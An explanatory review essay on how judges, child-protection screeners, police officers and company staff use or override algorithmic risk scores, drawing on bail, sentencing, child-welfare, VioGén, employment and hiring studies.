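The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports better clinical decisions overall but no significant change in patients' short-term outcomes. Among 9,691 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. With so few failures in either group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm. Better decisions may also matter most for rare conditions like the infant's, which hardly affect a two-week average.

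Expert reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate, and found no serious harm linked to the tool. The trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how well clinicians would resist a run of bad alerts. But if the tool misses a mistake, the clinician has at least examined the patient and made a plan, whereas a physician who starts from an AI's diagnosis may never form their own.

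## Judges given pretrial risk scores

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have missed court or committed a crime if released, so researchers need indirect methods to tell whether judges improve on risk scores. In the most detailed study so far, about nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm whose recommendations they overrode, and the rest did better. The study found no link between judges' performance and their years of experience.

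### From a score to a recommendation

A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before the case ends. Many scores are simple sums. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the sheet that Kentucky used from 2011 to 2013, when judges heard which risk band a defendant's total fell in but not the total itself. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending and 2 points each for a past misdemeanour conviction, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and an earlier missed court date. A defendant with all four had 13 points, the top of the "moderate" band, and one more point, for example for a felony conviction, put them in the "high" band.

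A recommendation combines a forecast with a decision about how much risk to accept, so it can change while the forecast stays the same. In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended that judges not demand money bail from defendants in the low and moderate bands. Those bands made up 90% of cases, but judges had been waiving money bail in only about a third. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) notes that a recommendation in line with the judges' existing habits would have covered scores below 4, not below 14.

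Judges can usually depart from a recommendation easily. Kentucky required a reason, but a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. What judges may consider depends on the stage of the case. In one large mid-Atlantic US city, bail judges may weigh a defendant's circumstances only if they bear on the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge passing sentence may also consider how much blame the offender deserves.

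### Outcomes that nobody sees

McKay describes a Kentucky defendant who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial. Nobody can check whether jailing him prevented anything, because nobody could observe what he would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. An algorithm that also released 80 would choose 70 of the same people, plus 10 whom the judge jailed. Of the 70, 7 commit misconduct. If none of the other 10 would have done so, the algorithm's rate is 7 in 80, or about 9%. If all 10 would have, it is 17 in 80, or about 21%. The algorithm's rate is lower than the judge's only if fewer than 5 of the 10 would have committed misconduct, and that number can't be determined from the court's records.

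The judge may have jailed those 10 defendants for good reasons that the score missed, such as a threat to a witness. Filling the gap with the outcomes of released defendants who had the same scores would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

Researchers can estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released when courts assign cases by rota, because judges who work the same shifts then receive similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone with a low score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate that would be seen if all low-scoring defendants were released, including those whom stricter judges jail. If no judge is that lenient, researchers can extend the trend across judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct from 11% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it from 12%, extending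 the line to a release rate of 100% gives 13%. This assumes that the trend continues, which is safer to assume when some judges already release almost everyone.

### The case for the algorithm

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) made the best-known case for trusting an algorithm over bail judges. By Albright's account, it found that letting an algorithm decide could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) cites the corresponding result that crime could fall by up to 24% with no change in the jail population. These gains are possible because judges were releasing many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones.

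Kleinberg and colleagues also trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was judges' tendency to treat noise as useful information.

In these simulations the algorithm replaces the judge, whereas real courts give the score to a judge who can override it.

### Sixty-two judges and one algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested how well judges choose which algorithmic recommendations to override, using 37,855 cases handled by 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a score for missed court dates, a score for new arrests, and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also listed facts that the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address, details of the charge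 and warnings from pretrial staff. Judges generally decided from the report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

The researchers compared the misconduct rate among the people each judge released with an estimate of the rate if the court had released the same number of people in order of their scores, lowest first. Keeping the number fixed separates skill from leniency. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but follows its ranking, will match the estimated rate exactly. A judge who picks different people will do better or worse depending on whether those people are safer. The comparison therefore measures the net effect of a judge's overrides, not their override precision.

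On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

These shares have wide margins of error. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 78% to 100% for judges who did worse than the algorithm, and from about 42% to 97% for those who did worse than chance. Most judges therefore clearly did worse than the algorithm, but it is less clear that most did worse than chance. The share who did worse than the algorithm also depends on which algorithm is used, and it rose to 95% against a more sophisticated one.

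The defendants judges jailed may have been less likely to commit misconduct than those they released. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if judges had released everyone. These figures imply that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. This is a rough figure, because an error of one point in the 14.7% would change it by about six points. Releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate but raised the number of people committing misconduct from about 13 to 15 per 100 defendants.

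Differences between judges reflected more than luck. When the estimated misconduct rate in a judge's cases was one point worse than the algorithm's in the first half of the period, it was on average 0.69 points worse in the second half. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10% reliably, which would be a problem for a court that wanted to grant authority based on override records.

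### What separates the better judges

To look for causes, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a "high-skill" and a "low-skill" group. The high-skill group included every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This was a looser standard than beating the algorithm, which 10% of judges did, so the group may have included some judges who did not beat it.

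Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Neither did gender, race, political party, a law degree, past work as a prosecutor or how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. But testing eight unrelated characteristics would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time, so this is weak evidence against appointing former officers.

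The groups also used the algorithm's inputs in much the same way. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using only those inputs, and both models did slightly worse than the algorithm. The high-skill judges did better than their model, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come from how they used information outside the score, or from inconsistency in their decisions.

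Low-skill judges were less likely than high-skill judges to release people whose pretrial reports listed no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted much. They were more likely to release people whose reports included warnings from staff, which did predict misconduct. But a model that included the information coded from the reports explained only 1.0 of the 3.5 points by which low-skill judges raised misconduct compared with the algorithm.

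Some of the rest may come from judges' reactions to unrelated cases. After handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants they saw over the next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one for white defendants. The violent case contained almost no information about the later defendants, and jailing more of them did not detectably reduce misconduct.

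The groups may also differ in how much attention they pay to race. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the low-skill group put more weight on demographic traits, mainly race, while the high-skill group put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford. With so few judges, both differences are borderline statistically significant. The court records offer similar evidence, since judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more similarly.

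High-skill judges also demanded money bail less often and ordered supervision of released defendants 13 percentage points more often. If supervision prevents misconduct, some of these judges may have succeeded by ordering it rather than by predicting which defendants would commit misconduct.

### Risk scores at sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk, non-violent offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off for recommending an alternative to prison or jail. Those who qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Judges therefore paid attention to the scores, although fewer than half of the offenders recommended for an alternative sentence received one.

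The policy did not achieve its designers' goals. Judges imprisoned fewer low-scoring offenders and more high-scoring ones, so the total number imprisoned stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

One reason was the treatment of young offenders, who have high scores because youth strongly predicts reoffending. Judges have traditionally been lenient with them because they consider young people less to blame. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points more for young offenders than for older ones. The actual difference was 4 points. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following every recommendation would have reduced imprisonment overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

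This finding weakens Kleinberg and colleagues' case. In the data, a judge who knowingly releases a risky 19-year-old looks the same as one who misjudged the risk. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that the same reluctance to jail young people affects bail decisions. If so, earlier research overestimated how badly judges predict risk.

### How a recommendation shields a judge

If a released defendant commits a violent crime, newspapers can name the judge, but nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. This gives judges a personal reason to be harsh. A recommendation to release can weaken that reason, because the judge would not bear all the blame.

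The threshold for acting on a forecast, $C_f/(C_f+C_m)$, shows how this could work if $C_m$ is how bad it is for the judge to release someone who then commits a crime, and $C_f$ is how bad it is for the judge to jail someone who would not have. If $C_m$ is nine times $C_f$, the judge will jail anyone with a risk above 10%. If a recommendation to release shifts some of the blame away from the judge and lowers $C_m$ to four times $C_f$, the threshold rises to 20%. The judge then releases defendants with risks between 10% and 20%, although the judge's estimate of their risk is the same.

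Albright used Kentucky's 2011 law to test whether recommendations influence judges only by conveying a forecast. Before the law added a recommendation, judges could already hear each defendant's risk band, and Albright estimates that they used it in about 80% of cases. If only the forecast mattered, the recommendation should have changed little. Instead, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Near the cut-off, the recommendation alone raised leniency by about 5 to 6 percentage points, or 30–40%.

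The clearest evidence comes from people facing minor charges who scored zero. Judges hardly needed an algorithm to identify these defendants as low-risk, yet leniency towards them rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, so the recommendation must have done more than inform judges about risk. Protection from blame is one possible explanation, but judges may instead have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes or avoid having to give a reason for an override.

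Evidence from elsewhere makes blame a more plausible explanation. Virginia let judges give longer sentences to sex offenders with high risk scores and made no provision for shortening sentences for those with low scores, yet average sentences fell. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. In interviews, many judges said they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have.

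A recommendation to detain can put pressure on a judge to follow it, because a judge who rejects it takes on extra blame. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Public scrutiny made these judges follow the algorithm more often without noticeably improving their decisions.

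In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that Kentucky's recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate risk had received lenient bail at similar rates. Most of the new gap came from differences between judges, not from individual judges treating the two groups differently. Judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often, possibly because they expected less political protection from it.

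### Randomized trials

The Kentucky and Virginia studies rely on policy changes and cut-offs, so other events could have influenced their results. In a randomized trial, chance determines whether a judge sees the score, which avoids this problem. Kosuke Imai, Eli Ben-Michael and their co-authors have run and analysed several trials of the Public Safety Assessment, which dozens of US jurisdictions use to score defendants on their age and eight facts about their criminal history.

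*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported early data from the first trial suggesting that the assessment widened an existing gap between judges' treatment of men and women but had little effect on racial differences. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that seeing the recommendation did not make judges' bail decisions more accurate, and that following it automatically would have made them less accurate.

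This second result appears to contradict the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm, probably because the two studies made different comparisons. The trial tested the recommendations unchanged, and they tended to be harsher than the judges' decisions when the two differed. Following them would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. Angelova and colleagues instead adjusted the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate. An algorithm can therefore rank defendants better than a judge and still give worse recommendations if its designers set the cut-off badly.

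In a newer trial in Utah, judges were harsher than the risk assessment. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files. Its figures imply that when the assessment recommended release without cash bail, judges granted it in 20% of cases if they could not see the recommendation and in 28% if they could. When the assessment recommended something stricter, judges still chose release without cash bail about 15% of the time, whether or not they saw the recommendation. As in Kentucky, a recommendation to release made judges more lenient but left most of their decisions unchanged.

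The Utah judges may also have noticed something that the recommendation missed. When the assessment recommended release but the judge had not seen it, 14.0% of defendants given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released without cash bail. But the judges may only have noticed differences in criminal record that a yes-or-no recommendation hides, and cash bail may itself have changed what defendants did later. Imai and colleagues warn that these raw rates cannot show who decided correctly.

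*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk assessment tools in criminal justice, concludes that the tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. A court that adopts a good algorithm but lets judges ignore it should therefore not expect the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated.

### The case for judicial discretion

Defenders of discretion can argue that accuracy is the wrong standard. A score is the same for everyone with the same record, but a defendant who has not been convicted deserves a decision based on their own circumstances. Courts also have aims besides preventing crime, such as punishing people only as much as they deserve. Finally, someone has to be accountable for taking away a person's liberty, and a formula has no conscience to appeal to and cannot be voted out of office.

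Most of the judges in these studies did not give defendants the individual attention described in the first argument. In the mid-Atlantic city, they generally decided before the hearing, and in Utah there was no hearing. Discretion does not provide individual justice when a defendant's chances of release depend on what a stranger did a few days earlier. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, describes a federal ruling that the cash-bail system in Harris County, Texas, was unconstitutional because judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice. Defenders of discretion could fairly reply that judges would do better with proper hearings, which these studies do not test. The minority of judges who outperformed the algorithm are also a reason not to abolish overrides.

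The argument that judges depart from risk scores to serve other purposes is weaker for bail than for sentencing. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, and Angelova and colleagues tested whether different priorities could explain the judges' results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they looked separately at defendants of different races, ages, education levels and charges, at least 74% did worse in every group. Leniency towards the young therefore cannot explain most of the judges' poor results. The argument does hold for sentencing, where the law allows several aims. Virginia's judges seem to have accepted a higher risk of reoffending to spare young people prison.

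Another argument for discretion is that a score can predict misconduct without showing what would prevent it. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types: those who would commit no misconduct with or without cash bail, those who would commit it only without bail, those who would commit it only with bail, and those who would commit it either way. A score that predicts what happens without bail gives the same high number to the second and fourth types, although bail helps only the second. Judges cannot see these types either, but a judge may be able to order drug treatment instead of bail, an option the score does not address. The finding that high-skill judges used such conditions more often fits this argument.

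Judges' accountability is harder to defend in its present form. Voters and newspapers punish judges when people they release commit crimes, but rarely when they detain someone needlessly, so judges are under pressure to detain people rather than to assess risk accurately. A recommendation such as Kentucky's moves part of the responsibility to legislators, who are also elected and who chose the cut-off in public. But a defendant still needs an explanation that a higher court can examine, and neither a score nor a judge who cites one instead of giving reasons provides it. Kentucky did require judges to explain their overrides, but a defendant can do little to contest an explanation as brief as "flight risk".

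## Child-protection screeners and police officers given risk scores

Bail judges often base their decisions on the same report that contains the risk score. Child-protection hotline workers have more information, because they also hear about the current allegation, which their scoring tools largely leave out. In two US counties, these workers often went against the score, and in one of those counties children did better when workers could see the score. Spanish police officers, who rate the danger to women reporting a violent partner, almost always accept the computed rating.

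### A tool that displayed wrong scores

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A hotline worker takes a report about a child, looks up the family's records, recommends for or against an investigation and then runs the tool, which produces a risk score. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation of some allegations, including physical and sexual abuse, so the score matters mainly in cases of possible neglect.

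The first version had two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. Each gave a score from 1 to 20, and workers saw only the highest score for any child in the family. A removal score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a supervisor could waive it.

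For about the first year and a half, a fault in the database queries replaced some facts about families with zeros. Most displayed scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made.

| Displayed score | Correct score | Share investigated |
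|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
| 11–15 | Same as displayed, or lower | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All such cases | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Too low to be mandatory | 57% |

Workers were better at correcting for scores that were too low than for scores that were too high. They investigated over-scored families about as often as correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale, where they investigated them somewhat less often. Their extra investigations of under-scored families seem to have been worthwhile. In the 11–15 range, more than half of the under-scored families they investigated later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

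These results don't show that workers noticed the fault. Workers who decided from the call and the records, and paid little attention to the score, would produce much the same pattern. One result suggests that they did decide this way. Among families whose correct score made an investigation mandatory, workers investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low.

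But the tool did have some effect on workers' decisions. After it was introduced, the overall investigation rate stayed near 45%, while the rate for these highest-risk families rose from 58% to 71%. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because workers who respond to high scores should investigate less when a high score is missing. Perhaps the tool made workers read the records more carefully, or the largest errors were too rare for their effect to be visible.

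Allegheny's workers could look up the facts that the tool had wrong, whereas the physicians in the heart-sound experiment could check the failing AI only against the recording. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might instead have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

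### The dispute over race

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) asked what would have happened if the county had let the tool decide. They assumed that the county would have investigated every child scoring 15 or more, which gives an overall investigation rate close to the real one.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
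|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The racial gap was smaller with workers than with the tool alone at every cut-off from 10 to 20. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the university group GroupLens' summary of the research, gives slightly different figures: 18 points for the tool alone and 7 for workers using it.

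Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors. Many thought the tool scored families too high for using public services or having contact with the courts, which is more common among poor and Black families. One family scored 20, but the child was already in custody, so the caseworker saw no use in investigating the home. In another case, the tool recommended no investigation of a mother who was allegedly withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The caseworker planned to override it because someone had made a similar report before.

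These are good examples of private information, but a smaller racial gap does not by itself show good judgment. Workers departed from the hypothetical rule for about 36% of children. Reversing a random 36% of the tool's decisions would have shrunk the gap to $1 - 2 \times 0.36 = 0.28$ of its size, from 20 points to less than 6. The tool was also better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was trained to predict. Cheng and colleagues reply that workers were trying to judge something else, such as whether a child is in danger now.

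Allegheny County says the tool itself reduces racial disparities. Its *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports that the tool cut the gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk referrals by 83%, from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Logan Stapleton, one of the researchers behind the 20-point figure, disagreed in an Associated Press investigation that the Pulitzer Center published, saying "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families" and calling the county's statements misleading. Among children reported for neglect in the tool's first years, it flagged 32% of Black children and 20.8% of white children for mandatory investigation, according to Marketplace's *Should an algorithm play a role in child welfare decisions*.

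The most recent study supports the county, though less strongly than the county's own summary does. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared about 80,000 referrals from before and after the county introduced the tool. The racial gap in investigations fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Among the highest-scoring families it fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. The overall reduction partly reversed in later years, but it lasted among the highest-scoring families. Vaithianathan led the tool's development, so the evaluation is not independent.

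The comparison with the tool alone is useful for judging what people contribute, although Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss it as "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The two sides mostly answer different questions, and their findings are compatible. The tool on its own would have widened the gap, while workers who had the tool narrowed it slightly.

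The table also gives some support to Stapleton's remark. The share of Black children investigated rose by 9 points after the tool was introduced, and the gap narrowed only because the share of white children rose by more. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who selected cases differently, found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children. Both patterns narrow the racial gap, but Black families would probably not see them as equivalent, because only the second lowers the share of Black children investigated.

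It is harder to establish whether the decisions became more accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted a case as missed if the county did not investigate and a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell by 22% for white families and 11% for Black families. But this count leaves out children who were harmed without anyone reporting it again. The workers did not find out what happened to families after their decisions, so they had little chance to learn which of their overrides were mistakes.

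### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county and measured harm with hospital records, which do not depend on what the child-protection agency chooses to investigate. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. The staff deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for a randomly chosen half of families. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and reflected the child's chance of entering foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20.

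A team of about five social workers met each weekday morning to make the decisions. One of them read the allegation aloud, and the team then looked at the score and talked until everyone agreed. The score was based almost entirely on the family's history and did not reflect the new allegation. It came with no recommendation, and nobody had to consult it, but teams wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

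Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. On its own this result is only suggestive ($p = 0.068$). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to abuse and neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations ($p = 0.046$), and all six components fell. Grimon and Mills had specified the components in advance but not how to combine them. Repeat reports and removals to foster care did not clearly change, although the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

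The teams achieved this without following the score. They investigated about 30% of families with or without it, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than low-scoring ones. Having the score changed which children they chose among those with the same score. For example, a team that investigates 30 of the 100 children who score 18 can do much better, without investigating more of them, if it picks the 30 in most danger.

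Two results suggest that this happened. When teams had seen the score, the children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm later, by 0.06 standard deviations. Investigators, who did not see the scores, found injuries on 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. The difference in harm was greatest among children with the highest scores. Among children who scored 20 and whom teams did not investigate, average harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above the norm without the tool and only 0.1 above it with the tool, though this difference was only marginally significant.

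When teams had the score, their notes more often mentioned siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty. Grimon and Mills think that the score quickly summarized the family's past, which freed the team to consider what had changed. The trial cannot rule out that a simple reminder to think about family history would have had some of the same effect. In about a tenth of the cases assigned a score, however, a temporary failure kept the team from seeing it, and those children did no better than the control group.

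The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that teams with the tool outperformed the tool alone. For legal reasons, the trial had no group in which the tool made the decisions, so Grimon and Mills estimated how it would have performed, using assumptions that favoured it. Teams with the tool still did slightly better if an investigation has a realistic effect, but the difference could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that they did at least about as well as the tool would have alone, while investigating fewer Hispanic and low-income children.

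In the same trial, teams without the tool investigated low-scoring Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other low-scoring children. This difference roughly disappeared when teams saw the score. Only 170 Black children took part, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### VioGén and the Spanish police

In 2007, Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén, a system for tracking violence against women by partners and former partners. When a woman reports an attack, a police officer fills in a standard questionnaire about the violence, the man's behaviour and her circumstances. A formula uses the answers to rate the risk that she will be attacked again. Until 2025 there were five risk levels: no apparent risk, low, medium, high and extreme. The level determines the minimum protection she receives, which ranges from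 advice and occasional contact to a constant guard. Police repeat the assessment as the case develops.

Officers may raise the computed level but not lower it. Eticas, a Barcelona organization that audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 external audit that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system's data and worked from public documents and interviews, but Spanish officials gave *The New York Times* the same figure in 2024.

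The newspaper's report, by Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré, describes the case of Lobna Hemid, who went to the police in January 2022 after her husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. An officer clicked through 35 questions, and the system rated her risk as low. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. The report also cites a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed. In 55 of those cases (56%), the rating had been negligible or low.

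The share of killed women who had low ratings can't be used to judge the formula without knowing how many women receive low ratings overall. If 85% of all assessed women were in the two lowest levels, the other 15% would account for 44% of the deaths, and a woman in the higher levels would be about 4.4 times as likely to be killed as one in the lower levels. The difference in underlying danger would be even greater if police protection saved some of the women with higher ratings. Because killings are rare and most women receive low ratings, a formula can sort women by risk fairly well and still give a low rating to most of those who die.

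Officers are better judged by how many of the 55 cases contained a warning that an attentive officer could have acted on, and how many similar warnings came to nothing. The 95% figure shows that officers seldom override the system, but not whether they are wrong to agree with it.

There is still reason to expect officers to override ratings more often than this. As with a missed case of sepsis, failing to protect a woman who is then attacked is much worse than protecting one who did not need it, so raising ratings can do more good than harm even if most of the increases prove unnecessary. The ban on lowering ratings is consistent with this reasoning, but it means officers can correct only ratings that are too low. When patrols are short, every rating that is too high takes protection away from someone else.

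A revised system, VioGén 2, came into use in January 2025. It removed the "no apparent risk" level, so every woman who reports violence now starts with at least a low rating and some follow-up. This protects women without depending on officers to override the computer's rating. It also makes the old and new death counts hard to compare, because "low" now includes women who would previously have been rated "no apparent risk".

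### Why the Americans overrode more

Allegheny's workers could depart from the score in either direction, but Spanish officers can only raise it, so only upward overrides can be compared. Allegheny's upward override rate, counting children whom workers investigated despite a score below 15, was about 16%, compared with at most 5% in Spain. The comparison is rough because the researchers chose the cut-off of 15 and workers were not told to follow it, but the difference is large.

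Access to other evidence is the most convincing explanation. In both US counties, workers weigh a score based mainly on the past against an allegation about the present. In Spain, the officer's own questionnaire produces the rating, so most of what the officer has learned is already in it. An officer who disagrees must rely on something the questions missed, such as how frightened the woman seems. The overlap between person and algorithm, in the sense used for radiologists, is much larger in Spain, so agreement is to be expected. If so, telling officers to be more sceptical would achieve little unless they also had new information, for example from neighbours or social services.

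Time per case explains less. The Colorado teams had many cases to get through each morning, and only about a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. The teams gained more from the score in longer discussions, but those discussions were also about harder cases. Seeing the score did not make discussions longer. A group may use ten minutes better than one officer working alone, and Allegheny's workers also consulted each other about difficult calls. But Colorado's larger teams did not clearly prevent more harm than its smaller ones.

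Training could matter, but these studies had no untrained group, so they cannot measure its effect. Before the Colorado trial, workers practised on examples in which the score should not decide the case, such as a clear allegation of sexual abuse against a family with no history. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that Allegheny's workers had learned to read the records before the tool existed, and ask whether people hired later would do as well. This question is more pressing in Spain, where officers who joined after 2007 have never had to rate these cases without VioGén.

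Blame is the hardest cause to test, and the best evidence comes from a different public service. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment in the employment offices of the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. The 86 caseworkers first recorded how long they expected each of 3,183 newly unemployed people to be out of work, then saw an algorithm's prediction for a randomly chosen half of these people. The aim was to direct help to those at risk of long unemployment.

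The caseworkers did the opposite, arranging early second meetings more often for people predicted to be unemployed only briefly, and those people found work faster. Yet the caseworkers' stated beliefs, measured again about three months later for 37% of the cases, had changed only slightly more than in cases without a prediction. The small change was reasonable, because the algorithm explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3% for the caseworkers' own guesses.

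Arni and Körtner attribute the extra meetings to what supervisors could see. A caseworker looks lazy if someone with a short prediction stays unemployed for months, whereas a long prediction provides an excuse. For example, if a caseworker expects a person to need 100 days without extra help, a prediction of 80 days means the caseworker must shorten the search by a fifth to avoid looking bad, while a prediction of 120 days requires no extra effort. Consistent with this explanation, caseworkers responded most strongly to a short prediction when they also expected a short search, which made the target seem within reach. Without a prediction, they did not give more meetings to the people they thought would find work quickly.

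The experiment did not vary whether supervisors saw the predictions, so blame remains only a plausible interpretation. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) likewise found, in 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and public services, that people consider their own legal and professional exposure when deciding whether to use AI. A Spanish officer who leaves a low rating unchanged can point to the system if the woman is attacked, while one who raises it has to justify the extra protection. Either this incentive or confidence in the ratings would lead officers to override few of them. Fear of blame also did not stop Allegheny's supervisors from declining to investigate many families marked as mandatory, even though a child's death afterwards would have been very hard to explain.

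Those supervisors waived between a fifth and a third of mandatory investigations, depending on the study, so they still used their own judgment. But requiring their approval did change behaviour. Allegheny's tool raised investigation rates mainly among the highest-scoring families, whereas the Colorado teams, who had no such rule, did not investigate high scorers more often. Allegheny's workers and supervisors also investigated 57% of the families whom the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory. A rule that makes overrides harder gets people to follow the score more often, whether or not the score is right. Such a rule cannot explain the Spanish figure, because officers there are free to raise a low rating and seldom do.

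## Company employees allowed to override forecasts

Companies can check more directly than police or judges can whether staff who override forecasts make better decisions, and whether experience helps. A company often learns within months whether a particular override was right, because it sees whether a new employee stays or stock sells, whereas police officers and judges may never find out.

### Recruiters who hired against a test

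*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms had introduced an online test of applicants' skills and personality. An algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). Recruiters saw the colour but could still hire the person they preferred.

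The main outcome was how long new workers stayed. Turnover was expensive for these firms because workers spent their first several weeks in paid training, and the median stay among those who had left was only 99 days. After a location adopted the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which a recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible to get an exception rate. For example, suppose six green and four yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A recruiter who hires one of each has preferred a yellow applicant to five greens, which makes five exceptions. Hiring two yellows would have made 12, so the exception rate is 5/12, or 42%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

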